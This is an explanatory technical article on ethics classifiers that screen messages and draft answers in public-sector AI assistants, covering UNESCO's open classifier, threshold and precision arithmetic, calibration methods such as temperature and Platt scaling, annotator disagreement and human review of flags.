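# Calibrated scores, thresholds and human review for ethics classifiers in public-sector AI assistants

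## What an ethics classifier does in a public-sector assistant

An ethics classifier is a model that scores a text against a list of ethical concerns, called labels, such as discrimination, disinformation or the exposure of private data. The text gets a score between 0 and 1 for each label. When a score reaches a preset threshold, the software flags the text as carrying that label. A text may carry several labels, but most carry none.

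Public bodies have started to run filters of this kind around AI assistants that answer questions about benefits, permits, taxes or schools. For example, Singapore's government technology agency offers its developers a filter for harmful text in English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, which Tan, Chua and colleagues describe in *LionGuard 2* (2025). Mistakes are more serious in a public service because people usually can't switch to another provider, as they can with a commercial chatbot. Someone who needs a housing allowance usually has only one office to apply to, and has legal rights against that office.

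### Where the classifier sits and what a flag can trigger

A classifier can check the user's message before it reaches the assistant's language model, check the draft answer before the user sees it, or run over stored logs of finished conversations, when nobody is waiting for a reply. Tan and colleagues built theirs to screen both messages and answers, and developers can also use it to look for unsafe responses while testing an application. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, also checks questions and draft answers, but *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains that these checks use a further call to a large language model.

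The classifier's position determines whom or what a flag concerns and when staff can act on it. A flag on a message concerns a member of the public, while a flag on a draft answer concerns the public body's own assistant. If a flag on a draft is wrong, the user still goes without an answer. A flag on a log comes too late to prevent anything, but it leaves time for somebody to read the whole conversation.

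The people who run the service decide what happens after a flag. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual consequences in *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?* Once a score reaches the threshold, a service may remove the content automatically or queue it for a human moderator. It may also block some features for the user, or count strikes and ban the user after a certain number. In one of the ICO's examples, a moderator who believes a user is in immediate danger passes the user's details to the emergency services.

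The ICO wrote this for services on which users post things to one another, and an assistant has no feed from which to take a post down. The equivalents, from mildest to harshest, are roughly these:

- The system writes a log entry, and the user notices nothing.
- The conversation goes into a review queue, where an official reads it.
- A warning appears beside the answer.
- The system withholds the answer and shows a standard refusal.
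- The user loses access to some or all of the service, for an hour or for good.

The ICO points out that moderation uses personal information at every stage. Even if the classifier's label is only logged, a public body that stores the word "disinformation" next to an identifiable claimant's message has created a record about that person.

### UNESCO's open classifier

A good example is the classifier that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, released in 2026 for anyone to download and use. It is based on UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a voluntary standard that its member states adopted in November 2021. UNESCO drew twelve labels from this text: mass surveillance, exposure of private data, discrimination and bias, gender harm, harm to children and vulnerable people, disinformation, cultural harm, environmental harm,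 the automation of life-and-death decisions, absence of human oversight, violation of human dignity, and "UN context risk", a rather vague label about the values of the United Nations.

The model is small by present standards, with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). UNESCO started from an existing safety classifier by the company Fastino Labs, which Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues present in *GLiGuard* (2026). The software writes the names of the labels in front of the text, with a marker before each name, and feeds the whole string to the network at once. Every position in the string can draw on every other, so the result at each marker depends on both the text and the other labels. A small second network turns each result into a single number *s*, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts to a score between 0 and 1. Each label is scored separately,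 so the scores for one text need not add up to 1, and a message can score high on both privacy and discrimination. A single pass yields all the scores. Zaratiana and colleagues measured delays up to 17 times shorter than those of much larger guard models that generate their verdicts piece by piece.

For the ethics version, UNESCO trained a small add-on to this network on 45,340 records. About 30,000 come from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of safety data. The other 15,340 are synthetic records that UNESCO generated with the open language model Qwen3-32B, based on the Recommendation. UNESCO had also planned to include harmless texts from its own institutional work but postponed this. The final training run took 29 minutes and cost about $1.40.

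Three quarters of the records are in English, and the rest are in French, Spanish and Russian. Arabic and Chinese, the other two official languages of the United Nations, are missing. An experiment with Arabic went badly, and UNESCO advises deployers to send texts in either language to human reviewers or a multilingual classifier.

The model card, the classifier's documentation page, has several example texts. Three of them appear below next to hypothetical messages that a public assistant might receive.

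| Label | Example of a violation from UNESCO | Borderline message (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | "We deploy facial recognition to track all citizens in public spaces." | A resident asks whether the council may run face-recognition cameras in the market square. |
| Discrimination and bias | "Our HR system rejects all candidates over 50." | A job seeker of 56 writes that an employer's software rejected everybody over 50, and asks where to complain. |
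| Absence of human oversight | "Deploy autonomous weapon systems that select targets without human approval." | A claimant writes that a computer stopped her payments and that no official ever looked at the file. |

The violations in the middle column are all written in the voice of someone who runs or orders the offending system. People who write to a public office are more likely to be subject to such a system, and they will use much the same words. The classifier therefore has to distinguish discussing a violation from committing one if it is to catch wrongdoers rather than complainants. To address this, UNESCO trained it on "hard negatives", harmless texts that resemble violations, including academic discussion of a violation. UNESCO concedes that some ambiguity remains and that people must make the final decision. The card has no separate error rate for hard negatives.

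UNESCO also ties each label to numbered paragraphs of its Recommendation, but a public body should check these references before relying on them. Those for discrimination (paragraphs 28–30), privacy (72–74) and gender (90–91) are correct, but several others are wrong. The mass surveillance label cites paragraphs 75–77, which concern open data and data sharing, while the rule against using AI for mass surveillance is in paragraph 26. The label for life-and-death decisions cites paragraph 38, on transparency, instead of the relevant rules in 26 and 36. The cultural harm label points to paragraphs on the environment and gender, although the chapter on culture begins at 94. The disinformation label points to paragraphs on development cooperation and job skills instead of 66 and 114. An official who used these incorrect references to explain a flag to a citizen would cite the wrong rule. It is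 unclear whether the same numbering guided the generation of the synthetic training texts.

UNESCO sets conditions for using the classifier. Deployers must apply the thresholds that come with the model, since at the default of 0.5 it flags every harmless text. They should log every escalation and have someone review it. The classifier must not block anything autonomously, and its flags should feed into a system in which humans make the final decision.

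This last condition rules out much of what live filters commonly do. It allows a log entry or a place in a review queue, but not withholding an answer on the spot, because no official can reach a decision in the few seconds a user will wait. A warning partly meets the condition, since it blocks nothing but reaches the user before any human has looked at the case.

All of this applies to version 1.2. UNESCO's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists an update to the model but gives no version number. UNESCO's model card describes version 2.0 as still planned, with a date that depends on funding. That version is to add Arabic and Chinese, using a multilingual base model.

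### Why people disagree about ethics labels

Ordinary safety labels mostly concern the text itself. A threat or a slur is harmful as it stands, and a reader can often recognise it without further context. This let Tan and colleagues arrange labels in levels, with discriminatory statements at level 1 and hate speech at level 2. By definition, text that reaches level 2 also meets level 1.

Most of UNESCO's labels concern conduct that the text reports or proposes. An age limit of 50 may be lawful for firefighters but not for clerks, and an eight-word message will rarely contain the facts needed to decide whether a limit is lawful. The standard behind the labels does not settle such cases either. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, limits on human rights must be "reasonable, necessary and proportionate", which is a test for a court or an official to apply with access to the case file.

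Annotators can therefore be expected to disagree more about ethics labels than about toxicity labels, and the evidence suggests they do but doesn't prove it. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, examined 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and purity. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was low to moderate, and it was lowest on authority, loyalty and purity.

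The annotators' disagreement also followed a pattern. Ren and colleagues gave a model an extra layer that learned each annotator's habits, and the model's score for predicting individual judgements rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Carelessness alone would not produce that gain. The annotators held fairly stable and different views, so a classifier trained on their merged labels learns a consensus that many of them did not share.

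People who label toxicity also disagree, but much of their disagreement disappears when they review their answers. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments and their context, first gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences, corrected slips, and counted cases where they accepted both answers as right as agreement. This brought the figure to at least 72% for every question. The remaining disagreements were mostly real differences in how they understood the comment.

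Annotators do sometimes agree on moral judgements. In *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset on the moral reasoning behind hate speech, annotators working with adapted guidelines reached substantial agreement or better in every moral category, with values of 0.61 or higher on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. This result covers only the Portuguese texts, because each of the other languages had a single annotator. Ordinary safety judgements are also disputed. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, collected to study how raters of different backgrounds diverge.

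Training seems to matter too. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralizing language, experts who judged 150 passages agreed with one another more than students did, and the everyday notion of moralizing was narrower than the working definition. An official who knows a label's definition may read a flag quite differently from a citizen who doesn't.

None of these studies compared ethics labels and toxicity labels on the same texts, and UNESCO's card has no figure for human agreement on its twelve labels. Some of the gap may come from the guidelines rather than the subject. Either way, every error rate for a classifier depends on the assumption that people can tell which texts carry the label, and that assumption is less safe than usual for ethics labels.

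### Measuring right and wrong flags

If a public-sector assistant receives 100,000 messages a day and 100 of them are real violations, the prevalence (the share of all texts in a deployment that really carry the label) is 0.1%. For simplicity, this example treats the twelve labels as one, so a flag for any of them counts.

Recall is the share of texts the classifier flags out of all those that actually carry the label. If recall is 0.8, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 violations and misses the other 20. A recall of 0.8 is close to the average of 0.82 across the twelve labels in UNESCO's own test, where recall ranged from 0.61 for life-and-death automation to 1.00 for environmental harm.

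The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. UNESCO reports a rate of 0.16%. At that rate, the classifier flags about 160 of the 99,900 harmless messages each day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | about 160 | about 99,740 | 99,900 |
| All messages | about 240 | about 99,760 | 100,000 |

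Precision is the share of flagged texts that really carry the label, here 80 out of 240, or one third. In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

An official who reviews the day's 240 flags will find that two out of three concern harmless messages, even though the classifier's false-positive rate is only 0.16%. That rate is the share of harmless messages that get flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. Because harmless messages outnumber violations by 999 to 1, flagging even a tiny fraction of them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

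The precision figures in UNESCO's own table are much higher, averaging 0.84 across the labels, but they come from a test on 752 synthetic violations. The test included no harmless messages, which make up almost all real traffic, so the only possible false flag was a violation given the wrong label.

The figure of 160 is uncertain because UNESCO measured the classifier's false-positive rate on 3,748 harmless texts, where 0.16% amounts to about six false flags. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06% to 0.35%. In the example, that means about 60 to 350 false flags a day, with precision ranging from about 58% down to 19%. The harmless texts also came from the same pool as the training data, and the classifier was much worse at recognising violations in freshly generated texts.

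## Turning a label's score into a calibrated probability

A label's score lies between 0 and 1. Reading 0.9 on the privacy label as a 90% chance that the message exposes private data is safe only if someone has checked that reading against texts whose true labels are known. The check is needed because of how the score is computed, which is easiest to follow in GLiGuard, the Fastino Labs model that UNESCO adapted.

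### From text to score

GLiGuard's main network computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word in its input. Scoring uses only the vectors for the markers in front of the label names.

The small second network expands each of these vectors to twice as many numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest into the number *s*, called the logit. Zaratiana and colleagues use the same network for every label, so any difference between two labels' scores comes from their vectors.

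A logit is a probability expressed as the logarithm of the odds, *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 to 0.88 and a logit of −3 to 0.05. Most calibration methods work on logits because corrections on that scale need only multiplication or addition.

The penalty used in training gives us good reason to expect scores to behave like probabilities. For each label, a text adds a penalty of −ln *p* if it carries the label and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where *p* is the label's score. If the network can't tell a group of texts apart, it gives them all the same score. When 70% of them carry the label, the average penalty is lowest at a score of 0.7.

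However, this 70% is a frequency in the training data. About a third of UNESCO's training records were synthetic texts written around its twelve labels, whereas in the example of the assistant with 100,000 messages a day, only one message in a thousand is a violation. Large networks also fit their training texts so closely that they can keep lowering the penalty by making the logits more extreme, which makes their extreme scores on new texts too confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described how a network's probabilities can get worse while its classification errors fall. Zaratiana and colleagues saw overconfident predictions in early experiments and added a term to the penalty that discourages extreme scores.

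The input for each score also includes the names of the other labels, so dropping UNESCO's "UN context risk" label may shift the scores of the remaining eleven. A public body that drops it should check the calibration again.

### Why the default threshold flags every harmless text

UNESCO calls the false-positive rate of 100% at the default threshold an artefact of GLiNER2, the software library underneath, and gives no further explanation.

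The likely cause is a rule in GLiGuard's published algorithm. When several labels can apply, the software returns every label that scores at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring label if none does. This is harmless in GLiGuard's own multi-label tasks, because Zaratiana and colleagues include a "benign" label that the software can return for an innocent text. UNESCO's list has twelve concerns and no "benign" label. A question about passport office opening hours might score 0.03 on privacy and less on everything else, and the software would still return "privacy". Lowering the threshold to 0.4, as Fastino's instructions do for multi-label tasks, wouldn't help, because all the scores would still be below it.

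Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it fits a rate of exactly 100%. It also fits UNESCO's results on violations, where F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.802 with the default threshold and 0.817 with the tuned ones. If the scores were far too high for every label, wrong labels should have lowered the default threshold's F1 much further. The other possibility is that each harmless text really does score above 0.5 on some label.

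A deployer can find out in an afternoon whether the fallback rule or the scores are causing false flags. UNESCO's sample code sets the library's threshold to 0, so that the library returns all twelve scores, and then compares them with its own threshold. The fallback rule never applies. If a few hundred harmless messages go through this code with a threshold of 0.5 and hardly any are flagged, the rule was causing the false flags. If nearly all are flagged, the scores are too high and need correcting.

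### Two meanings of "calibrated"

UNESCO's remedy is a file called "calibrated_thresholds.json", which holds one threshold for each label. The name could mislead readers, because UNESCO tuned the thresholds on labelled data but the file does not change the scores. If the threshold for privacy were 0.93, the software would flag every text that scored 0.93 or higher, but a text at 0.93 could still have a 90% chance of exposing private data or a 30% chance.

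Calibration here means adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 70% of texts scored 0.7 carry the label. If the adjustment preserves the order of the scores, applying it to the threshold too keeps the same texts flagged. A reviewer who sees a calibrated score of 0.3 knows that about three in ten such texts carry the label, and can compare scores across labels. A public body also needs calibrated probabilities if it wants to derive a threshold from the relative harm of false flags and missed cases.

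UNESCO's model card has no figure for calibration in this sense, so anyone who wants probabilities from the classifier has to measure its calibration and correct its scores with their own data.

### Measuring calibration

The usual starting point is a reliability diagram. It groups labelled texts into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of texts in each bin that actually carry the label against the bin's average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the label's scores are too high.

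Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With *N* texts in total and *n* in a given bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n*/*N*) × |share with the label − average score|

Studies of safety filters usually compute a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that compares the filter's confidence in its verdict with the share of verdicts that are correct. A score of 0.05, for example, counts as 95% confidence in "harmless". With either version, an ECE of 0.10 means that the stated figure is off by ten percentage points on average.

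For a rare label, this average can be very misleading. Suppose that in the example all 240 flagged messages score 0.9 and all the others score 0.001. Only a third of the flagged messages are real violations, so a score of 0.9 overstates the risk by 57 percentage points. But these messages are 0.24% of the traffic, so the error adds only 0.0014 to the ECE. Bins with equal numbers of texts don't solve the problem, because with ten such bins the 240 flagged messages would share the top bin with 9,760 others.

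The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the text carries the label and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The table compares both measures for three ways of scoring the day's messages.

| Scores given to the 100,000 messages | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 for every message | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 for the 240 flagged, 0.001 for the rest | 0.0022 | 0.0015 |
| 0.33 for the 240 flagged, 0.0002 for the rest | 0 | 0.0007 |

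The first row gives every message the same score, so it is useless as a classifier, yet its ECE is perfect. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods with nearly 2,000 experiments, uses a constant prediction like this to argue against ranking methods by ECE. The Brier score ranks the three rows sensibly, with the corrected scores first and the overconfident ones last. It is the sum of miscalibration and what *CalArena* calls refinement error, the failure to separate texts with the label from texts without it. Correcting the scores afterwards can never reduce refinement error, so if the correction lowers the Brier score, calibration must have improved.

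A single error figure doesn't show whether the errors fall on harmful or harmless texts. The class-conditional error does, because it is computed separately for each group. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier doesn't get zero on it, so it has to be read with care. If 70% of the texts scored 0.7 carry the label, the score is calibrated, but the verdict "flag" is always right on the harmful texts and always wrong on the others. The comparison still helps locate confident mistakes. In a public service, a large error on harmless texts means that innocent people's messages get high scores.

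### How far off safety classifiers are

Nobody has published calibration figures for UNESCO's twelve labels, so the evidence comes from general safety filters. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave six general-purpose language models the same test, using 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, about half of them harmful. For each item, the model chose between option A, flag, and option B, don't flag, and its probabilities for the two letters served as its confidence.

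Among the five models that Hu ranks, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. A sixth, a larger Qwen model, had an ECE of 0.126, but Hu treats that result as indicative because the model ran at mixed numerical precision. All six were overconfident. Llama's calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items, mostly with high confidence. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five but missed 54% of the harmful items, so a model with a low ECE can still be a poor filter.

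One of the seven benchmarks resembles the task of an ethics classifier. It describes everyday actions that are either morally acceptable or not, with no toxic wording for the models to use as a cue. The six models' average ECE on it was about 0.23, the second-highest of the seven, after 0.28 on a broad collection of harmful answers. This is weak evidence that moral judgements are harder to calibrate, since it comes from only one benchmark.

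Models built as safety filters do somewhat better. The four that Hu tested had ECEs between 0.076 and 0.178, although two of them were trained on data that overlap with the test. Hu didn't test them on the moral benchmark because they aren't made for it. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models of this kind on twelve datasets. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for users' messages and 0.114 for assistants' answers, and the models made most predictions with more than 90% confidence.

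Calibration error varied widely around the averages. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on one set of messages and 0.681 on another. On answers to manipulated prompts, its ECE was 0.105 when the language model Llama 2 wrote the answers and 0.494 when another model, Solar, wrote them. If a public body replaces the language model behind its assistant, its answer filter may therefore become poorly calibrated, even if the filter itself hasn't changed.

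More recent models still have the problem. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), seven systems had ECEs between 0.059 and 0.274 on a safety task. GPT-6-Luna sorted cases decently, scoring a random case of one class above a random case of the other 84% of the time, but its ECE was 0.230. The best result came from a model adapted to the task with labelled examples. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the lowest average ECE was 0.0875, from a filter that works differently from most, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classified well but gave unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* also measured the share of all texts on which a filter is wrong with more than 90% confidence. For a rare label, that share can be small enough to overlook, as the ECE can. In the example, 160 confident false flags a day would be only 0.16% of all messages, so a public body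 learns more from the number of such errors than from their share.

### Temperature scaling

All the corrections below adjust the classifier's output without changing the classifier. They differ in how many parameters they fit and how many labelled texts they require.

| Method | Corrected probability | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid(*s*/*T*) | Labelled texts to fit one number |
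| Platt scaling | sigmoid(*as* + *b*) | Labelled texts, with enough of both classes to fit two numbers |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase fitted to the data | Many labelled texts across the whole range of scores |
| Contextual calibration | sigmoid(*s* − *s*₀), with *s*₀ the logit of a blank text | No labelled texts |

The labelled texts must not be in the classifier's training data, because its confidence on training texts does not indicate its confidence on new ones.

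Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T*. A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Practitioners usually choose the *T* that minimises the training penalty, described above, on the new texts. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half, over 20 random splits.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | ECE before | Fitted *T* | ECE after |
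|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 0.198 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 0.125 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 0.169 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 0.194 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The corrections are large, and at a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 shrinks to 0.62. The verdicts stay the same because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign.

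The method helped much less in Liu and colleagues' study. They fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others, as a deployer without labelled data might do. WildGuard's average ECE on messages fell only from 0.144 to 0.140, and that of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on answers, rose from 0.114 to 0.145. The two studies used different models, but the source of the fitting data probably explains a good part of the gap, since Hu's two halves came from the same pool. A public body should expect an improvement like Hu's only if it fits the temperature on its own traffic.

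Temperature scaling cannot restore gradations that a classifier's scores have lost. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a filter that outputs only a label with one that first writes out its reasoning. A single temperature cut the label-only filter's ECE from 0.043 to 0.015. The reasoning filter had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, apparently because the reasoning had already determined the verdict when the software read the probability. With false positives limited to 1%, the reasoning filter kept only about a tenth of its recall.

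### Why a label needs its own intercept

Llama's remaining error, 0.118, points to a limit of the method. A temperature can make a wrong flag less confident, but it can't move a score across 0.5. If only a third of the texts scored 0.9 carry the label, their score should be about 0.33, but even a very high temperature only lowers it to just above 0.5.

Platt scaling (1999) uses a slope *a* in place of the temperature and adds an intercept *b* that shifts all the logits up or down. The next table shows both methods on hypothetical data for one label. The data contains 900 labelled texts, 85 of them real violations, with only four distinct logits to keep the arithmetic short.

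| Logit | Score | Texts | Violations | Real share | Best temperature (*T* = 1.29) | Platt (*a* = 0.75, *b* = −2.22) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | 0.05 | 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

A program fits *a* and *b* by trying values until the total penalty over the 900 texts stops falling. For a text with logit 3, 0.75 × 3 − 2.22 = 0.03, and the sigmoid of 0.03 is 0.51. The best temperature hardly helps, because it moves both high and low scores towards 0.5, which lowers the top scores a little but makes the bottom ones worse. Temperature scaling reduces the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.126, while Platt scaling reduces it to 0.062.

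The difference is due to the base rate, the share of texts that carry the label. Adding up the probabilities for all 900 texts gives the expected number of violations. After temperature scaling the sum is 267, about three times the actual number. After Platt scaling it is 85, which matches the actual number because the value of *b* that minimizes the penalty makes the two totals equal.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) also found that temperature scaling alone often left systematically biased probabilities in tasks with many classes. It added an intercept for each class, which for a yes-or-no label amounts to Platt scaling. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) points out that the probabilities are miscalibrated even when the base rate hasn't changed, so the slope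 needs correcting as well as the intercept.

For the same reason, each of the twelve UNESCO labels needs its own *a* and *b* rather than one shared temperature. Environmental harm and life-and-death automation differ in how often they occur, how well the classifier detects them and probably how high their scores are. A message can have two labels or none, so its corrected probabilities shouldn't be rescaled to add up to 1, as software for mutually exclusive classes does by default.

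The intercept reflects the base rate of violations in the texts used for fitting. In the table, 9.4% of the texts are violations, compared with 0.1% of the example assistant's traffic. Probabilities fitted on such a sample would be far too high in the live service unless the deployer weights the sample or corrects for the difference in prevalence.

Platt scaling can also fail when no single smooth S-shaped curve fits the whole range of scores. If every violation in a small sample scores higher than every harmless text, the penalty keeps falling as *a* grows, and the fitted probabilities end up almost exactly 0 or 1. A common mistake is to apply the formula to the scores instead of the logits. In Berta and colleagues' experiments on older models for tabular data, this made predictions worse than leaving them uncorrected, while Platt scaling on logits was among the three best methods overall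 for yes-or-no tasks.

### Isotonic regression and larger samples

Isotonic regression drops the assumption about the curve's shape and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It starts from the observed shares and merges neighbouring groups whose shares are in the wrong order. With the data in the table, it would return 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50. But suppose only 20 texts had been labelled in the top group and 3 of them were violations. That share, 15%, is lower than the 20% in the group below, so the method would merge the two groups and give both a probability of 23/120, or 19%.

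The result is a step function, so all texts on one step get the same probability. Reviewers can no longer tell which of these texts are more urgent, and no threshold can separate them. In score ranges where the sample happens to contain no violations, the probability is exactly 0, which a few dozen harmless texts can't justify.

Berta and colleagues found that methods that sort scores into steps often lower the ECE but worsen the Brier score. Smooth curves did better, and a variant of isotonic regression that joins the steps with straight lines beat the standard version. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) tested five methods on 21 classifiers and is less favourable to Platt scaling. It found that beta calibration (related to Platt scaling, with one more parameter) and Venn–Abers predictors (related to isotonic regression) improved calibration more consistently than Platt scaling or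 isotonic regression, though no method was best in every case. Berta and colleagues also rank beta calibration near the top, but in their tests on tabular data Venn–Abers barely improved on the raw scores. Neither benchmark covers text classifiers, so a deployer has to compare two or three methods on its own data. For a label with a few dozen violations, Platt scaling is the sensible default.

With more data, isotonic regression can work well. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study, used classifiers to sort segments of text into eleven categories. Training had given rare categories extra weight, which inflated their raw probabilities. The team collected reference labels for 4,549 segments and split them into three parts, for fitting the correction, estimating error rates and checking the result. The Brier score improved for ten of the eleven categories.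 The estimated share for one category, experiential and metaphor-based techniques, was still 25.0% when the real share was 15.6%. The classifier also recognised this category worst.

### Correction without labelled data

Contextual calibration is useful to a deployer who has no labelled texts and whose guard model is itself a language model. The deployer gives the model a blank text, such as a single space, and records the probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". Since a blank text contains nothing to judge, any preference for one answer must come from the model's bias. The deployer then removes this bias by dividing the probabilities for a real message by those for the blank text and rescaling the results to add up to 1. On the logit scale, this means subtracting the blank text's logit from the message's, which is the same as adding an intercept without having to fit it.

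Liu and colleagues found that, for users' messages, the method lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of every guard model they tested except WildGuard. Llama Guard 2's, for example, fell from 0.229 to 0.200. For answers, the method often raised ECE, and MD-Judge's rose from 0.114 to 0.333.

The method treats a blank text as equally likely to be safe or unsafe, whereas WildGuard reasonably rates a single space 99.5% safe. So the correction raises a message's chance of being unsafe from 1% to 67%. On two sets of requests that are harmful by design, the corrected scores had an ECE close to zero, but on a more mixed set from OpenAI, WildGuard's ECE rose from 0.338 to 0.587. Almost all messages to a public-sector assistant are harmless, so the method would push their scores in the wrong direction.

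Batch calibration replaces the blank text with the average over a batch of real, unlabelled messages. It has the same flaw because it treats the average message as neutral. Liu and colleagues found that it did worse than contextual calibration on users' messages for most models.

### Labels with few positive examples

Fitting an intercept for each label requires examples of each kind of violation, and these are scarce. A random sample of 4,549 messages from the example assistant would contain four or five violations across all twelve labels. The mental-health pilot avoided this problem by labelling more segments from some score ranges than from others, then weighting each segment by the inverse of its chance of selection.

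In the example, a team could read all 240 messages flagged in a day and a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,760 unflagged ones. Each flagged message counts once and each sampled unflagged message about a hundred times. If violations are spread evenly over the labels, a day's flagged messages include about seven violations for each label, so collecting 50 per label takes a little over a week and means reading about 1,800 flagged messages. The weak point is the unflagged sample, because the classifier misses 20 violations a day and a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none of them. If it contains one, that violation counts as a hundred, and the estimate of missed violations is five times too high.

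Until enough examples have come in, the labels can share information. One way is to fit all the slopes and intercepts together and add a second penalty for straying from the average:

total penalty = prediction penalty over all labels + λ × sum over labels of [(*a* − average *a*)² + (*b* − average *b*)²]

A label with hundreds of violations has enough data to outweigh the second part and gets its own curve. A label with three violations stays close to the average of the others. λ sets how strongly each label's curve is pulled toward that average, and one can choose it by the Brier score on held-out texts. Berta and colleagues' results on tasks with many classes support this kind of restraint. The best method in their tests had many parameters and a penalty suited to the number of samples and classes. Without a penalty, the same parameters were hardly better than a single temperature.

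Sharing can also mislead. If scores for "absence of human oversight" run unusually high because so many claimants complain about automated decisions, the average intercept will be too high for that label, and three examples are too few to reveal the error. The service should mark such a probability as provisional. A correction that is right on average for a label can also be wrong for some of its texts, such as the Russian messages. *RCProb* (2026) notes that one can examine calibration separately within any identifiable subgroup.

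UNESCO's test texts cannot replace local data for calibration. The classifier's F1 averaged 0.817 on the first test but 0.447 on a second test with freshly generated texts, a drop UNESCO attributes to memorised surface patterns. A calibration curve fitted to the first set of texts would therefore overstate the classifier's reliability in the live service.

### What a probability means when annotators disagree

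The statement "Of the texts scored 0.7, about 70% really carry the label" makes sense only if each text either carries the label or doesn't. Ren and colleagues found that trained annotators often disagree about moral labels, and in consistent ways. If 70% of annotators would label a message "discrimination", the right score depends on what it is meant to predict. It should be close to 1 if the majority decides whether the message carries the label, but 0.7 if the score is meant to predict what a single annotator would say.

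One solution is to train the classifier to predict the share of annotators who would flag a text. If a fraction *f* of annotators flagged it, the training penalty −*f* ln *p* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*) is lowest at *p* = *f*. opus-research's *Opus Moderation 1*, a small toxicity classifier, works this way, and a score of 0.5 on one of its toxicity labels is intended to mean that half of the annotators would flag the comment.

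The classifier's developers settled on training with the share of annotators who said yes after three failed attempts. Earlier versions converted each share to a yes or no and gave the rare "yes" cases extra weight. Their scores were so high that in one version the sensible thresholds were between 0.86 and 0.98. That version also flagged 12.1% of harmless sentences that mention an identity, such as a man saying he is gay and loves his husband. Training on the shares without extra weight lowered that rate to 4.0%, but because both things changed at once, the gain can't be credited to the shares alone. The developers call the scores calibrated but report no ECE or Brier score.

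The approach also reveals labels on which annotators rarely agree. Among 600,000 comments, none was labelled "severe toxicity" by more than 53.5% of its annotators, and almost none by a majority. The classifier's F1 for that label was 0.10. Some ethics labels could well have the same problem, and it would help a deployer to know before launch that a threshold of 0.5 would never produce a flag for them.

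Benchmarks tend to leave out texts on which people are torn. For one of the seven sources in Safety-Flag, human raters had scored toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu dropped all items with a 3. This makes the test cleaner, but its calibration errors then don't show how reliable the scores are on such borderline texts. A language model wrote texts for UNESCO's training set, and the model card mentions no human votes on them. Even a perfect score on such data would predict whether a text resembles what the language model produces for "discrimination", not whether an equality officer would call it discrimination.

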